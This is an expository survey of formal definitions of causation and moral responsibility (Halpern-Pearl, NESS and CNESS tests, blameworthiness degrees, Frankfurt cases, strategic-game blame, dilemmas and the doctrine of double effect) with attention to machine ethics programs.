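Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner dead. C's shot is clearly a cause of the death, but A's loading is not, since nobody fired the gun A loaded. The 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition counted the loading as a cause because it allowed considering a case in which B shot and C did not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in response. The modified version also gives the right answer, because keeping B's and C's actions as they actually were does not make the death depend on A.

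Beckers then changes one thing, so that C fires only if B does not (C = ¬B). The events are the same as before, and A's loading seems just as irrelevant. Changing A alone still makes no difference, and neither does changing B alone, because B would then kill the prisoner with the gun that A loaded. But if A does not load the gun and B pulls the trigger, C does not fire and the prisoner lives. The combination "A loads and B does not shoot" satisfies all three conditions, so the loading becomes part of a cause.

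| Test | A loads | B does not shoot | C shoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | no | no | yes |
| NESS with chains | no | yes | yes |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | part of a cause | part of a cause | yes |
| CNESS | no | no | yes |

A's loading fails the NESS test because a loaded gun that B does not fire is never a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the death. B's not firing passes the NESS test because it leads to C's shot, but it fails the CNESS test because B would also have caused the death by firing.

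A defender of the Halpern-Pearl definition could reply that being part of a cause is a weaker status than being a cause. This reply is hard to sustain, because when two assassins' bullets strike at the same moment, each assassin is also only part of a cause. The definition can implicate them only if being part of a cause is enough to implicate someone.

A better reply is that the model leaves out something important. Halpern often deals with problem cases by adding variables that describe how an outcome came about. Here one could add H, which equals 1 if B's bullet hits the prisoner:

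H = A ∧ B

C = ¬B

D = H ∨ C

If H is held at its actual value of 0 and only B changes, C does not fire, B's bullet does not hit, and the prisoner lives. B's restraint is therefore a cause on its own, so condition 3 excludes the combination that included A's loading. The CNESS test gives the same results in this longer model, although the two tests disagree about the shorter one. B's restraint now passes the CNESS test because it leads to the death through C, whereas his shot would have led to it through H.

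The problem with this reply is that whoever builds the model can influence the verdict. Halpern shows this with a forest fire for which lightning and an arsonist's match were each sufficient. In the plain model, the lightning and the match are both parts of one cause. If one adds a variable for whether the match alone started the fire, the lightning becomes a cause and the match is not part of any cause. Halpern considers this a merit, since the added variable shows what the modeller cares about, but it is more worrying when the modeller has a stake in the verdict, as the arsonist's lawyer would.

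The modified definition also has trouble with a case that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. The definition counts only the leader as a cause, because the victim would have lived if the leader had not acted, and condition 3 then excludes every combination of a follower with the leader. The CNESS test counts the followers too. A defender of the definition could again add a variable, this time for whether the victim died from the leader's bullet alone. Holding that variable at 0 makes the death depend on the followers' shots.

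Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), the Halpern-Pearl definitions remain the most influential, but some authors have stopped looking for a single definition and accept several. New proposals keep running into difficulties. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) shows that adding the empty phrase "C or not C" to every equation changes what one condition of Andreas and Günther's 2025 definition requires. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that their account of blame would work equally well with several other counterfactual definitions of causation.

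### Omissions and too many causes

A gardener whose job is to water some plants fails to do so, and they die. It seems natural to say that his failure caused their death. But the Queen did not water them either. If P = 1 means that the plants live, and G and Q equal 1 if the gardener and the Queen respectively water them, then

P = G ∨ Q

Neither the gardener nor the Queen waters the plants, so G and Q are both 0. The plants would have lived if either had watered them, so the but-for test counts both failures as causes of their death. The chained NESS, Halpern-Pearl and CNESS tests do too, because anything that passes the but-for test also passes them. All four tests also count as causes the failures of everyone else who could have watered the plants.

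One could avoid this by denying that omissions are ever causes, but then someone who lets a child drown in front of her would not have caused the death. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, allow omissions as causes, but say an agent omits an action only when the action was possible and the agent did not perform it. This excludes people who could not have reached the garden in time, but not the Queen if she was nearby and able to water it.

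Many philosophers think norms explain why people name the gardener's failure to water the plants as the cause and ignore the Queen's. The gardener was supposed to water them, and the Queen was not. The norm may be a moral rule, the duties of a job or what usually happens.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that structural equations alone cannot explain causation, and adds a theory of defaults. In a later version by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, an action or omission counts as a cause only if the imagined situation in which the outcome does not occur is at least as normal as what actually happened. When unwatered plants die, the gardener's failure to water them can therefore count as a cause, but the Queen's cannot, because watering plants is normal for a gardener and not for a Queen.

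Norms also help distinguish cases that share an equation but seem different. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Survival requires either the antidote or the absence of poison, and both are present, so the equation has the same form as the one for the two simultaneous bullets. But most people would say the antidote didn't cause the survival. Halpern points out that treating it as a cause requires imagining a situation with poison and no antidote, which is not at least as normal as the actual one. That rules out the bodyguard's action as a cause, while the two assassins who shoot simultaneously still count as causes because it would have been more normal for neither to shoot.

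Adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison would also solve this case, without appealing to norms. The antidote neutralised none, so it would no longer pass the NESS, CNESS or Halpern-Pearl test. No such variable would exclude the Queen, because her watering would have saved the plants in the same way as the gardener's.

### Whether norms make responsibility circular

Causation is supposed to be one of the grounds for holding someone responsible. If the gardener counts as a cause only because he neglected his duty, the argument from causation to responsibility may seem circular.

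The argument need not be strictly circular. The gardener's duty to water the plants is a forward-looking responsibility, which he had before anything died. Whether he is responsible for their death is a backward-looking question. We can tell from his contract that he had the duty without first deciding who is to blame. The argument would be circular if the relevant norm were something like "the person to blame for the death is its cause".

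A less obvious problem is double counting. If the breach of duty helps make the gardener a cause and also makes him blameworthy, the causal condition is no longer an independent check on blame. Sarmiento and colleagues use La Fontaine's fable of the wolf and the lamb to illustrate why such a check matters. The wolf accuses the lamb of disturbing his drinking water. The lamb replies that he is drinking more than twenty steps downstream, so the wolf instead accuses him of speaking ill of him, which would have had no effect on the water even if it were true.

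Wright's solution is to divide an investigation of legal liability into three stages. Investigators first identify conduct that could be wrongful, then ask whether it contributed to the harm, and finally consider whether other causes reduce or remove the person's liability. Only the second stage is purely factual. On this approach, the Queen's failure to water the plants is as much a cause as the gardener's, but she is not responsible because she neglected no duty. The long list of causes is harmless as long as nobody treats causation as enough for responsibility. Wright thinks "the cause" usually means "the responsible cause".

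Keeping norms out of causation also helps with dilemmas. Suppose the unmanned aircraft crashes on the village, and crashing on the outpost would have been just as wrong. A test that considers only imagined situations at least as normal as the actual one might exclude the outpost crash, on the ground that the two wrongs are not comparable. Choosing the village would then not count as a cause of the villagers' deaths, even though they would have lived if the software had chosen the outpost. It seems better to say that the choice caused the deaths and to consider separately whether the software or anyone else is responsible.

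### Causes in a sequence of events

A planning agent has to track sequences of events that change the state of the world. Computer scientists describe such worlds in action languages, which state the conditions under which each event can occur and its effects. Programs for ethical reasoning often skip the intermediate events. Sarmiento and colleagues cite programs that treat a man's death as a built-in effect of pulling the trolley lever. Other programs compare the states before and after the action and attribute every change to it. If a hitman shot one of the people on the track before the trolley arrived, this method would attribute that death to the agent at the lever.

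Berreby and colleagues' program works out the causal links itself. It distinguishes automatic events, which occur as soon as their conditions hold, from actions and omissions, which also depend on an agent's choice. An event causes an automatic event by making its conditions true, but it can only enable an action. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. Legal theorists disagree about whether someone in John's position also causes the harm, and the programmer can add a rule under which he does.

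With this distinction, we can say that A, the loader, enabled B to shoot, even though B did not. Berreby and colleagues think enabling can matter morally even when the other person does not act. For example, they consider someone who knowingly gives an alcoholic a cocktail culpable even if the alcoholic does not drink it. They do not use the NESS test, and they leave overdetermination and preemption to later work.

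Sarmiento and colleagues adapt the NESS test to deal with both. Their program works backwards from an outcome. At each step it finds a minimal set of facts that was sufficient for what happened next, identifies the events that made those facts true, and then looks for what triggered those events.

In their main example, a village takes its drinking water from a lake. A factory that makes speakers discharges wastewater into the lake. A factory that makes life-saving medicines normally treats its wastewater first, but its treatment plant is broken. Either factory's untreated discharge is enough to make the water too polluted for the village's water plant. The speaker factory starts production, and the medicine factory starts later. One way to write out the sequence is:

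| Time | Event | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Speaker factory starts | There is speaker wastewater |
| 1 | Wastewater enters the lake | Pollution reaches the limit |
| 2 | Village water plant fails | The village has no drinking water |
| 3 | Medicine factory starts | There is medicine wastewater |

The village lost its water because the water plant failed at time 2, and the plant failed because wastewater had entered the lake at time 1. Wastewater could enter the lake if there was speaker wastewater, or if there was medicine wastewater and the treatment plant was broken. Only the speaker wastewater existed at time 1, so the program traces the harm to the speaker factory. The speaker factory would not count as a cause under the but-for test, because the medicine factory would have polluted the lake anyway.

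If both factories start at time 0, both sets of conditions hold at time 1. Each factory's decision is a necessary element of one set, so both decisions are causes. The medicines may make that factory's decision easier to justify, but they do not change what it caused.

Timing does not always determine which actions count as causes. In another example, inspired by Stanley Milgram's experiments, a man is strapped to electrodes in a circuit with two parallel switches. Someone closes one switch. A moment later, a second person closes the other switch just as a third turns on the power, and the man gets a shock. Sarmiento and colleagues count all three actions as causes. They considered leaving out the second switch because the first was already closed, but no current could flow until the power came on, and by then both switches were closed. They conclude that the order of the switches may affect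 how responsible each person is, but not who caused the shock.

Their method assumes that time passes in separate steps and that every event has a predictable result. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) extends causal analysis in action languages to quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. It offers two definitions of a cause and supports one of them with a modified but-for test. It also acknowledges that examples may be the only way to show that such definitions match people's intuitions.

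## What responsibility requires beyond causation

In the example inspired by Milgram's experiments, the person who turns on the power is one of the causes of the man's shock. But most people would not hold that person responsible for the shock if they reasonably believed that nobody was connected to the circuit. Responsibility requires knowledge and control as well as causation. How much blame an agent deserves may also depend on what the agent intended and how much the agent would have had to give up to act differently.

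None of these can replace causation. In the loader case, B never fired, so Beckers holds that A is not responsible for the death, even if A loaded B's gun because he was convinced that B would shoot the prisoner.

### What the agent knew

Beckers starts from the idea that a responsible agent believed she could have avoided responsibility by doing something else. As a definition this is circular, because it uses the notion it is supposed to define. Three proposals remove the circularity by comparing probabilities. They rely on the agent's epistemic state, which is what she believed before acting, written as probabilities over causal models and contexts. The agent meets the knowledge condition if, by her own probabilities, some alternative action

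- would have made the outcome less likely (a condition drawn from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of blameworthiness)
- would have been less likely to cause the outcome (Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, 2012)
- would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left its probability the same while being less likely to cause it (Beckers).

The proposals often agree, because the best way to make sure that something happens is usually to cause it. Beckers separates them with a case in which two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb. The bomb has three detonators, and any one of them can set it off:

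D1 = S1 ∧ ¬S2

D2 = S2 ∧ ¬S1

D3 = S1

B = D1 ∨ D2 ∨ D3

Assassin 2 reasonably believes that assassin 1 will turn on switch 1 with probability 0.6. He turns on switch 2, which guarantees an explosion. But assassin 1 leaves switch 1 off, so detonator 2 sets off the bomb.

| | Switch 1 on (probability 0.6) | Switch 1 off (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch 2 on** | explosion through D3; switch 2 is not a cause | explosion through D2; switch 2 is a cause |
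| **Switch 2 off** | explosion through D1 and D3; leaving switch 2 off is a cause | no explosion |

Turning on switch 2 raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but lowers the probability that assassin 2's action will be a cause of it from 0.6 to 0.4. Surprisingly, he can count as a cause even when he leaves his switch off. Detonator 1 works only if switch 2 is off, so leaving it off contributes to the explosion, although detonator 3 would have been enough. The NESS, Halpern-Pearl and CNESS tests all give this result.

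Under Braham and van Hees's condition, assassin 2 is therefore not responsible for an explosion he knowingly made certain, though he is responsible under the other two conditions. Beckers concludes that avoiding the outcome matters more than avoiding being its cause.

Adopting the but-for test would make Braham and van Hees's condition give the right answer in this case, but the test gets an easier case wrong. Under the but-for test, leaving the switch off is never a cause, since detonator 3 would have set off the bomb anyway, and assassin 2 would therefore be responsible. But the test also implies that neither assassin is a cause when their bullets strike together.

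An agent's probability of causing an outcome still matters when she cannot change the probability of the outcome. In a firing squad of ten trained marksmen, each is certain that the others will shoot, so she believes that the prisoner will die whatever she does. Under the condition drawn from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, none of them is responsible, because no alternative would make his death less likely. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Under his condition, each marksman is responsible, because she could have avoided causing the death by holding her fire, without making it any more likely.

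Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner might answer that certainty of this kind is rarely reasonable. Suppose each marksman thinks that each of the other nine has an independent 10% chance of failing to shoot. The chance that all nine fail is one in a billion, so her shot raises the probability of death and she meets their condition. But the increase is so small that any measure based on it will make her almost blameless.

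Beckers's measure avoids this. It compares the agent's action with the one that would have made the outcome least likely, breaking ties by choosing the action least likely to cause it. A responsible agent's degree of responsibility is the increase in the probability of the outcome, plus a weight α times any increase in the probability of causing it. In the bomb case, assassin 2's degree is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, with no α term because his action lowered his probability of causing the explosion. If a marksman is certain that the others will shoot and that all the bullets will strike together, her degree is 0 + α × 1 = α. Beckers does not give α a value, so his definition leaves open which of the two is more responsible.

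The measure matches some experimental results. Suppose assassin 1 is known to be reliable and assassin 2 almost never shoots, but this time both shoot, and either shot would have been enough to kill the victim. Assassin 1 had reason to think that the victim would live unless she shot, so the measure gives her a higher degree. Kirfel and Lagnado likewise found that when either action was enough for the outcome, participants assigned more responsibility to the agent who acted typically. When the outcome required both actions, participants assigned more to the agent who acted atypically.

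All these calculations use the agent's own beliefs, so they can assign careless agents too little responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes that a medicine is harmless and gives it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. The doctor would have known of the danger if he had not been too lazy to read the warnings. Similarly, a drunk driver may have thought that an accident was unlikely. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would replace the agent's probabilities with those he should have had. This fits the usual requirement that an agent could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, but somebody has to decide what the agent should have believed, and they expect people to disagree about that.

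### What the alternative would have cost

Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, and did nothing. Sacrificing himself would have lowered the probability of Tom's death from 1 to 0, the largest drop possible, yet people do not usually blame someone in Bob's position. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat cost as a mitigating factor. Their degree of blameworthiness for an outcome, relative to one alternative, is

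δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of the outcome. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than what the agent did. Each is set to 0 if it would otherwise be negative. N controls how much cost matters and is greater than the cost of any available action. The agent's overall degree is the highest degree that any alternative gives.

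In one of their examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would not help the first five, but it would lower the sixth person's probability of dying to 0.2. If the agent does nothing, his degree of blameworthiness for the first five deaths is 0, because he could not have made them less likely. For the sixth death, δ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Suppose pulling the lever would have cost him 2 units more than doing nothing, and N is 10. His degree is then

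0.8 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.64

If another lever would have lowered the probability by only 0.7 but at no extra cost, his degree would be 0.7, because the formula uses the alternative that gives the highest degree.

The choice of N matters a lot. With the single lever, the degree is about 0.78 if N is 100 and about 0.27 if N is 3. As N grows, cost stops mattering and the degree approaches δ. If N is only slightly greater than the cost of Bob's life, his degree is close to 0, while a very large N makes him almost fully blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to depend on the situation. They give no rule for choosing it, so two people who agree on every probability and cost could still disagree about how much to blame Bob.

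The costs are also open to dispute because they come from a utility function that represents the agent's own preferences. Someone who cares enormously about keeping his shoes dry would therefore be less blameworthy for letting a stranger drown. Using a reasonable person's utilities would avoid this, but people would have to agree on what those are.

In *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, Cao and Naumov (2019) raise the further question of whether only the extra cost should count. They discuss a 2011 case in which a van ran over a two-year-old girl in Foshan, China. Eighteen people passed by before someone helped her, and she later died. Some people defended the passers-by, arguing that helping could be expensive. In an earlier case, a court had ordered a man who took an injured woman to hospital to pay 40% of her medical costs.

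Suppose helping the girl would have cost 1,000 yuan, and one passer-by was on his way to spend 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for his ill child. Paying for her treatment instead would have cost him nothing extra, so on a relative measure he has no excuse. Cao and Naumov think the full 1,000 yuan is a better measure of his sacrifice. They accept that extra cost is the better measure when a company skimps on safety and a small additional expense would have prevented an accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula might still excuse the father if the model weighed his child's lack of a wheelchair against helping, but then much of the verdict would again depend on whoever builds the model.

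The formula does not work for praise. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, the formula gives Bob full credit for Tom's survival, because Bob could have shot him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy action with a default, such as doing nothing, and require that the agent intended the good outcome.

### What the agent intended

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intended an action if he had an alternative and none offered him a higher expected utility. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to run over the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was and would have preferred not to.

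Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if he would have acted differently if his action would not have affected it. One can test this in a causal model by holding the outcome at the value the action would give it, whichever action the agent takes. If some alternative action is then at least as good for the agent, he acted partly to bring about that outcome.

In the original trolley case, an agent who prefers fewer deaths pulls the lever. If the man on the side track were going to die whatever the agent did, pulling the lever would still be better because it would save the five, so the agent did not intend the man's death. If the five were going to survive whatever the agent did, leaving the lever alone would be better because the man would live too, so the agent did intend to save the five.

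In the loop version, the result depends on how one writes the model. Under the equation given earlier, O1 = 1 − O2, the five survive only if the man dies. If he would die whatever the agent did, the five would survive even if the agent left the lever alone. Pulling it would then achieve nothing, so the agent intended the man's death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also describe a model that separates the collision from the death. Let TH = 1 if the trolley hits the man, D = 1 if he dies, and TS = 1 if the trolley stops before it reaches the five:

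D = TH

TS = TH

If D (the man's death) is held at 1 and the agent leaves the lever alone, the man is dead but nothing has stopped the trolley, so the five die as well. Pulling the lever is still better, so the agent did not intend the man's death. But if TH (the trolley hitting the man) is held at 1, the trolley stops even if the agent leaves the lever alone, so the agent did intend the trolley to hit him.

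Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the model without a separate collision is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. Many people will doubt that so much can depend on what the agent can imagine. An agent who knows that the collision will be fatal acts no better just because he can imagine the man surviving it. Anyone who objects to using people as a means could reply that the collision is itself a serious harm, so whether the agent also intended the death does not matter.

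The rough definition needs two refinements. Suppose a man plants a bomb to kill two people, and either death would have been reason enough. He would still have planted it if it had no effect on one of them, so the rough definition implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by holding several outcomes fixed together, provided none is redundant. They also consider a surgeon whose risky operation kills a patient. She operated to affect whether the patient lived, but she did not intend the patient to die, because an agent intends only the best result she thought possible.

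An agent probably does not have to intend an outcome to be responsible for it, since the drunk driver did not intend to hit anyone. Braham and van Hees require only that the agent intended the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention as a component of moral responsibility but leave open how to combine it with their degree of blameworthiness. Beckers suggests that intention may belong in a later definition of blame and praise.

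### Whether the agent could have done otherwise

The control condition is usually stated as the principle of alternative possibilities, under which someone is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates the principle's appeal with Kurt, who steals John's lunch. People would normally blame him, but not if they learned that someone had brainwashed him into it.

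One argument for the principle relies on "ought implies can". If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, and if she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained. The argument covers only blame, because someone who does something praiseworthy has no obligation to do otherwise. Philosophers such as Lemmon, who gave up "ought implies can" to allow for moral dilemmas, cannot use it.

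Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not interfere. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will force him to perform the action, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain, only if Jones is going to decide differently. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

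Frankfurt's explanation is that Black's readiness to intervene made the action unavoidable but played no part in producing it. People usually accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse because they assume it explains why the person acted. Frankfurt therefore proposes a replacement principle, under which a person is not responsible if he did something *only* because he could not have done otherwise. This principle still excuses Kurt if he stole the lunch only because of the brainwashing.

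In a version that Beckers discusses, as do Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have got Jones to shoot Smith. This is a case of preemption, and the poisoning counts as a cause of the death under the NESS, CNESS and Halpern-Pearl tests. If Jones knew nothing about Black, he believed that Smith would live unless he poisoned him, so he also meets all three knowledge conditions.

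Suppose instead that Jones is certain Black would succeed. His degree of blameworthiness is 0, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider reasonable. They compare him with a voter who helps elect a candidate the army was certain to install anyway. Under Beckers's condition Jones is still responsible, like the marksmen, because he could have avoided causing the death by poison without making it more likely.

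One reply to Frankfurt from defenders of the principle is that it applies only in ordinary circumstances, without hidden manipulators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of the counterexamples are fairly ordinary. For example, a driving instructor with dual controls lets a learner steer right but would have turned the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else. And if people can be responsible without having alternatives, even if only in strange cases, then having alternatives is not part of what responsibility is.

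Another reply is that Jones kept his general ability to decide differently, just as a man without a car still knows how to drive. But this seems too weak, since the principle was supposed to concern what a person could do in his actual situation. Others point out that Jones could have avoided performing the action *on his own*. Frankfurt's supporters call such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubt that they matter, because if Jones had not acted on his own, Black would have taken full control of him.

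The most influential reply concerns how Black knows when to intervene. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If this sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something settled his decision in advance, and anyone who thinks that this rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If it does not, Jones could still have decided differently after Black saw the sign, so he had an alternative.

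Derk Pereboom tried to avoid both problems with a case about tax evasion. Joe is inclined to claim an illegal deduction, and he could change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurred to him. Nothing determines whether one will. Unknown to Joe, a device in his brain would make him cheat if it detected such a reason. None occurs to him, and he cheats. Joe seems responsible and could not have decided otherwise, although nothing settled in advance that he would decide on his own. Alfred Mele and David Robb removed the sign. In their case, a process in Jones's brain will produce the decision at a particular moment unless he makes the same decision himself. Critics reply that blocking every other decision is hardly different from determining the one he makes.

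Defenders have also revised the principle to allow for earlier choices. A man who becomes violent when drunk may be unable to stop himself from punching someone, but he is responsible if he could have chosen not to drink. This revision deals with many everyday counterexamples, but not with Jones, whose responsibility does not seem to depend on anything he did earlier.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Martin Fischer argues that someone can accept Frankfurt's claim that responsibility does not require control and still think that people are not responsible if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. Black plays no part in what Jones actually does, whereas determinism would apply to every step of Jones's deliberation.

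Fischer and Mark Ravizza later distinguished two kinds of control. The learner driver has "guidance" control because she steers the car herself, but she lacks "regulative" control because she could not have made it go anywhere but right. They think responsibility requires only guidance control, which an agent has if the process that produces her action can respond to reasons for acting differently. On their view, determinism does not remove guidance control.

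### Testing for a strategy to prevent the outcome

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, turn the principle of alternative possibilities into a formal test. They describe a situation by listing its possible plays, each of which combines every agent's action with an outcome. A coalition C is blameable for a statement φ in a play if

- φ is true in that play
- C had a strategy such that φ is false in every play in which C follows it, whatever the other agents do.

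A coalition can have a single member, as in Naumov and Tao's example of a 2018 shooting in California, in which a four-year-old boy killed his two-year-old cousin. Police arrested the girl's grandfather. In the model, he can either hide the gun or leave it exposed, and there are three possible plays: he hides it and she lives, he leaves it exposed and she lives, or he leaves it exposed and she dies. In the third play, he is blameable for her death because hiding the gun would have guaranteed that she lived.

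He is blameable under this test only if he had a strategy that guaranteed the girl's survival. If there were also a play in which he hides the gun and she still dies, he would have no such strategy and would not be blameable, however much safer hiding it was. Similarly, the agent who could have lowered the sixth person's probability of dying from 1 to 0.2 is not blameable for the death under this test, although his degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula could be as high as 0.8.

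Because the test relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, Frankfurt's objection applies to it. Jones had no strategy that would have kept Smith alive, so he is not blameable for Smith's death. He is blameable only for poisoning him, which he could have avoided. The unmanned aircraft's software could be in the same position. Suppose the software selects the village, but the operator would have ordered the aircraft there if the software had selected the outpost. The software's selection still causes the crash on the village, but the software could not have prevented it.

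The test can also make too many agents blameable, because it leaves out duties and costs. The Queen could have kept the gardener's plants alive by watering them, so under the test she is blameable for their death. Cao and Naumov add a limit on cost, under which a coalition is blameable to degree s if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome at a cost of at most s. In their simplified version of the Foshan case, either of the first two passers-by could have saved the girl at a cost of 1,000 yuan, and the third arrived too late. Each of the first two is blameable to degree 1,000. A higher degree means a greater sacrifice and so less blame.

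Neither version requires the agent to know about its strategy. Naumov and Tao acknowledge that an agent can hardly be blameworthy for not using a strategy it did not know it had, but they leave the question of knowledge to later work. A Queen who had never heard of the plants would fail all three knowledge conditions, but under the strategy test she would be as blameworthy as the gardener.

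## Responsibility when every option is bad

An agent in a dilemma could have prevented any one of the bad outcomes, but only by bringing about another. So whether the agent is responsible depends on which outcome one asks about.

### Alice and Bob

Naumov and Yew compare two situations. In the first, an agent must go left, which kills Alice, or right, which kills Bob. In the second, it can also take a neutral action, which kills one of them at random. Under the strategy test, the agent is blamable for something that happened if one of its actions was certain to prevent it.

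If Alice dies, the agent is blamable for her death because going right would have saved her. It is not blamable for the fact that Alice or Bob is dead, because it had no way to save both. These verdicts are the same in both situations. The neutral action might kill either person, so it is not certain to prevent either death. If the agent takes it and Alice happens to die, the agent is still blamable for her death because it could have gone right.

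Yet only the first situation is a dilemma under Naumov and Yew's definition, which requires every action to force a particular one of the outcomes. They use this difference to prove that nobody can define "faces a dilemma" in terms of blame. Let p mean that Alice dies, so that ¬p means that Bob dies, and let Bφ mean that the agent is blamable for φ. Consider every formula that one can build from p, "not", "if … then" and B. If the same person dies in both situations, each of these formulas has the same truth value in both:

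- The formula p has the same value because the same person is dead.
- If two formulas each have the same value in both situations, so do formulas that combine them with "not" or "if … then".
- Bψ could differ only if the neutral action were certain to prevent ψ. But that action can lead to either death, so it is certain to prevent ψ only if ψ is false whoever dies. In that case ψ did not happen, and the agent is not blamable for it in either situation.

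The agent faces a dilemma between p and ¬p in the first situation but not in the second. Every formula about blame has the same truth value in both situations, so none is equivalent to the statement that the agent faces this dilemma.

A machine that can only calculate blame would therefore get the same results whether or not it could have left the choice of victim to chance, so it could not warn its operator that it was about to decide who would die. But calculating blame already requires a list of the machine's actions and their possible outcomes, and that list is enough for a programmer to add a direct check for dilemmas.

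The proof covers only all-or-nothing blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degrees of blameworthiness give slightly more information. If we ignore costs and the neutral action gives each person an equal chance of dying, an agent that goes left has a degree of 1 for Alice's death, while an agent that takes the neutral action has a degree of 0.5 for each death. We can therefore tell from the degrees whether an agent took the neutral action, but not whether an agent that went left could have taken it instead.

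### Whether leaving it to chance avoids the choice

An agent that takes the neutral action singles nobody out, so Alice's family cannot complain that it picked her. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) discusses a form of responsibility that fits this idea, based on "seeing to it" that something happens. Roughly, an agent sees to an outcome if its action guaranteed the outcome and the outcome was not already inevitable. Without the second requirement, every agent would be responsible for the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that goes left sees to Alice's death, while one that takes the neutral action sees to neither death, although it could have prevented whichever one occurs.

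But the agent still knows that its action will kill somebody. If it has a duty to each person not to expose them to a serious risk of death, going left violates its duty to Alice, while gambling violates its duties to both people. Gambling also seems to spread the blame without reducing it, since the two degrees of blameworthiness are each one half and add up to 1.

Gambling looks worse when the harms are unequal. Suppose going left kills one person, going right kills five, and the neutral action is equally likely to lead to either result. Gambling then kills three people on average, two more than going left. It still removes the dilemma under Naumov and Yew's definition, so the absence of a dilemma does not mean that the agent has an acceptable option.

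As with chance, an agent that does not know which action kills whom faces no dilemma under Naumov and Yew's definition. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) argues that the strategy test also needs adjusting when agents have imperfect information. One natural adjustment would require that the agent knew which action would have saved Alice. A machine that switched off its camera before choosing would then face no dilemma and could not be blamed for her death. Avoiding this result requires asking whether the agent could reasonably have known more.

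Naumov and Yew's framework allows an action that ends the game so that nothing follows, but they point out that having such an action does not let an agent escape a dilemma. Their definition of blame handles this case badly. An action with no outcomes trivially prevents everything, so an agent that could have ended the game would be blamable even for the fact that one of the two died. Few real machines can end the game in this sense, since an unmanned aircraft, for example, still crashes if its software shuts down.

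### The doctrine of double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. For example, many people think a pilot may bomb a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, but may not bomb the civilians to demoralise the enemy, even if the same number would die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who held that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if he does not intend the death and uses no more force than necessary.

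The traditional doctrine has four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Some versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argues that agents must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm.

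A programmer who implements the doctrine of double effect has to give each of its conditions an exact meaning. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) applies the doctrine to a runaway train that is about to kill five workmen. The agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, or push an onlooker off a bridge to stop it. HERA, a software library described in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel), checks the conditions in causal models with utilities. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a logic that can express what an agent believes and intends.

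The table shows what each version requires.

| Condition | Berreby and colleagues | HERA | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act itself | it does not remove anyone's right | its utility is at least 0 | no rule forbids it |
| Intention | same rule as for means | the modeller lists what the agent intends | the agent intends a good effect and no bad ones |
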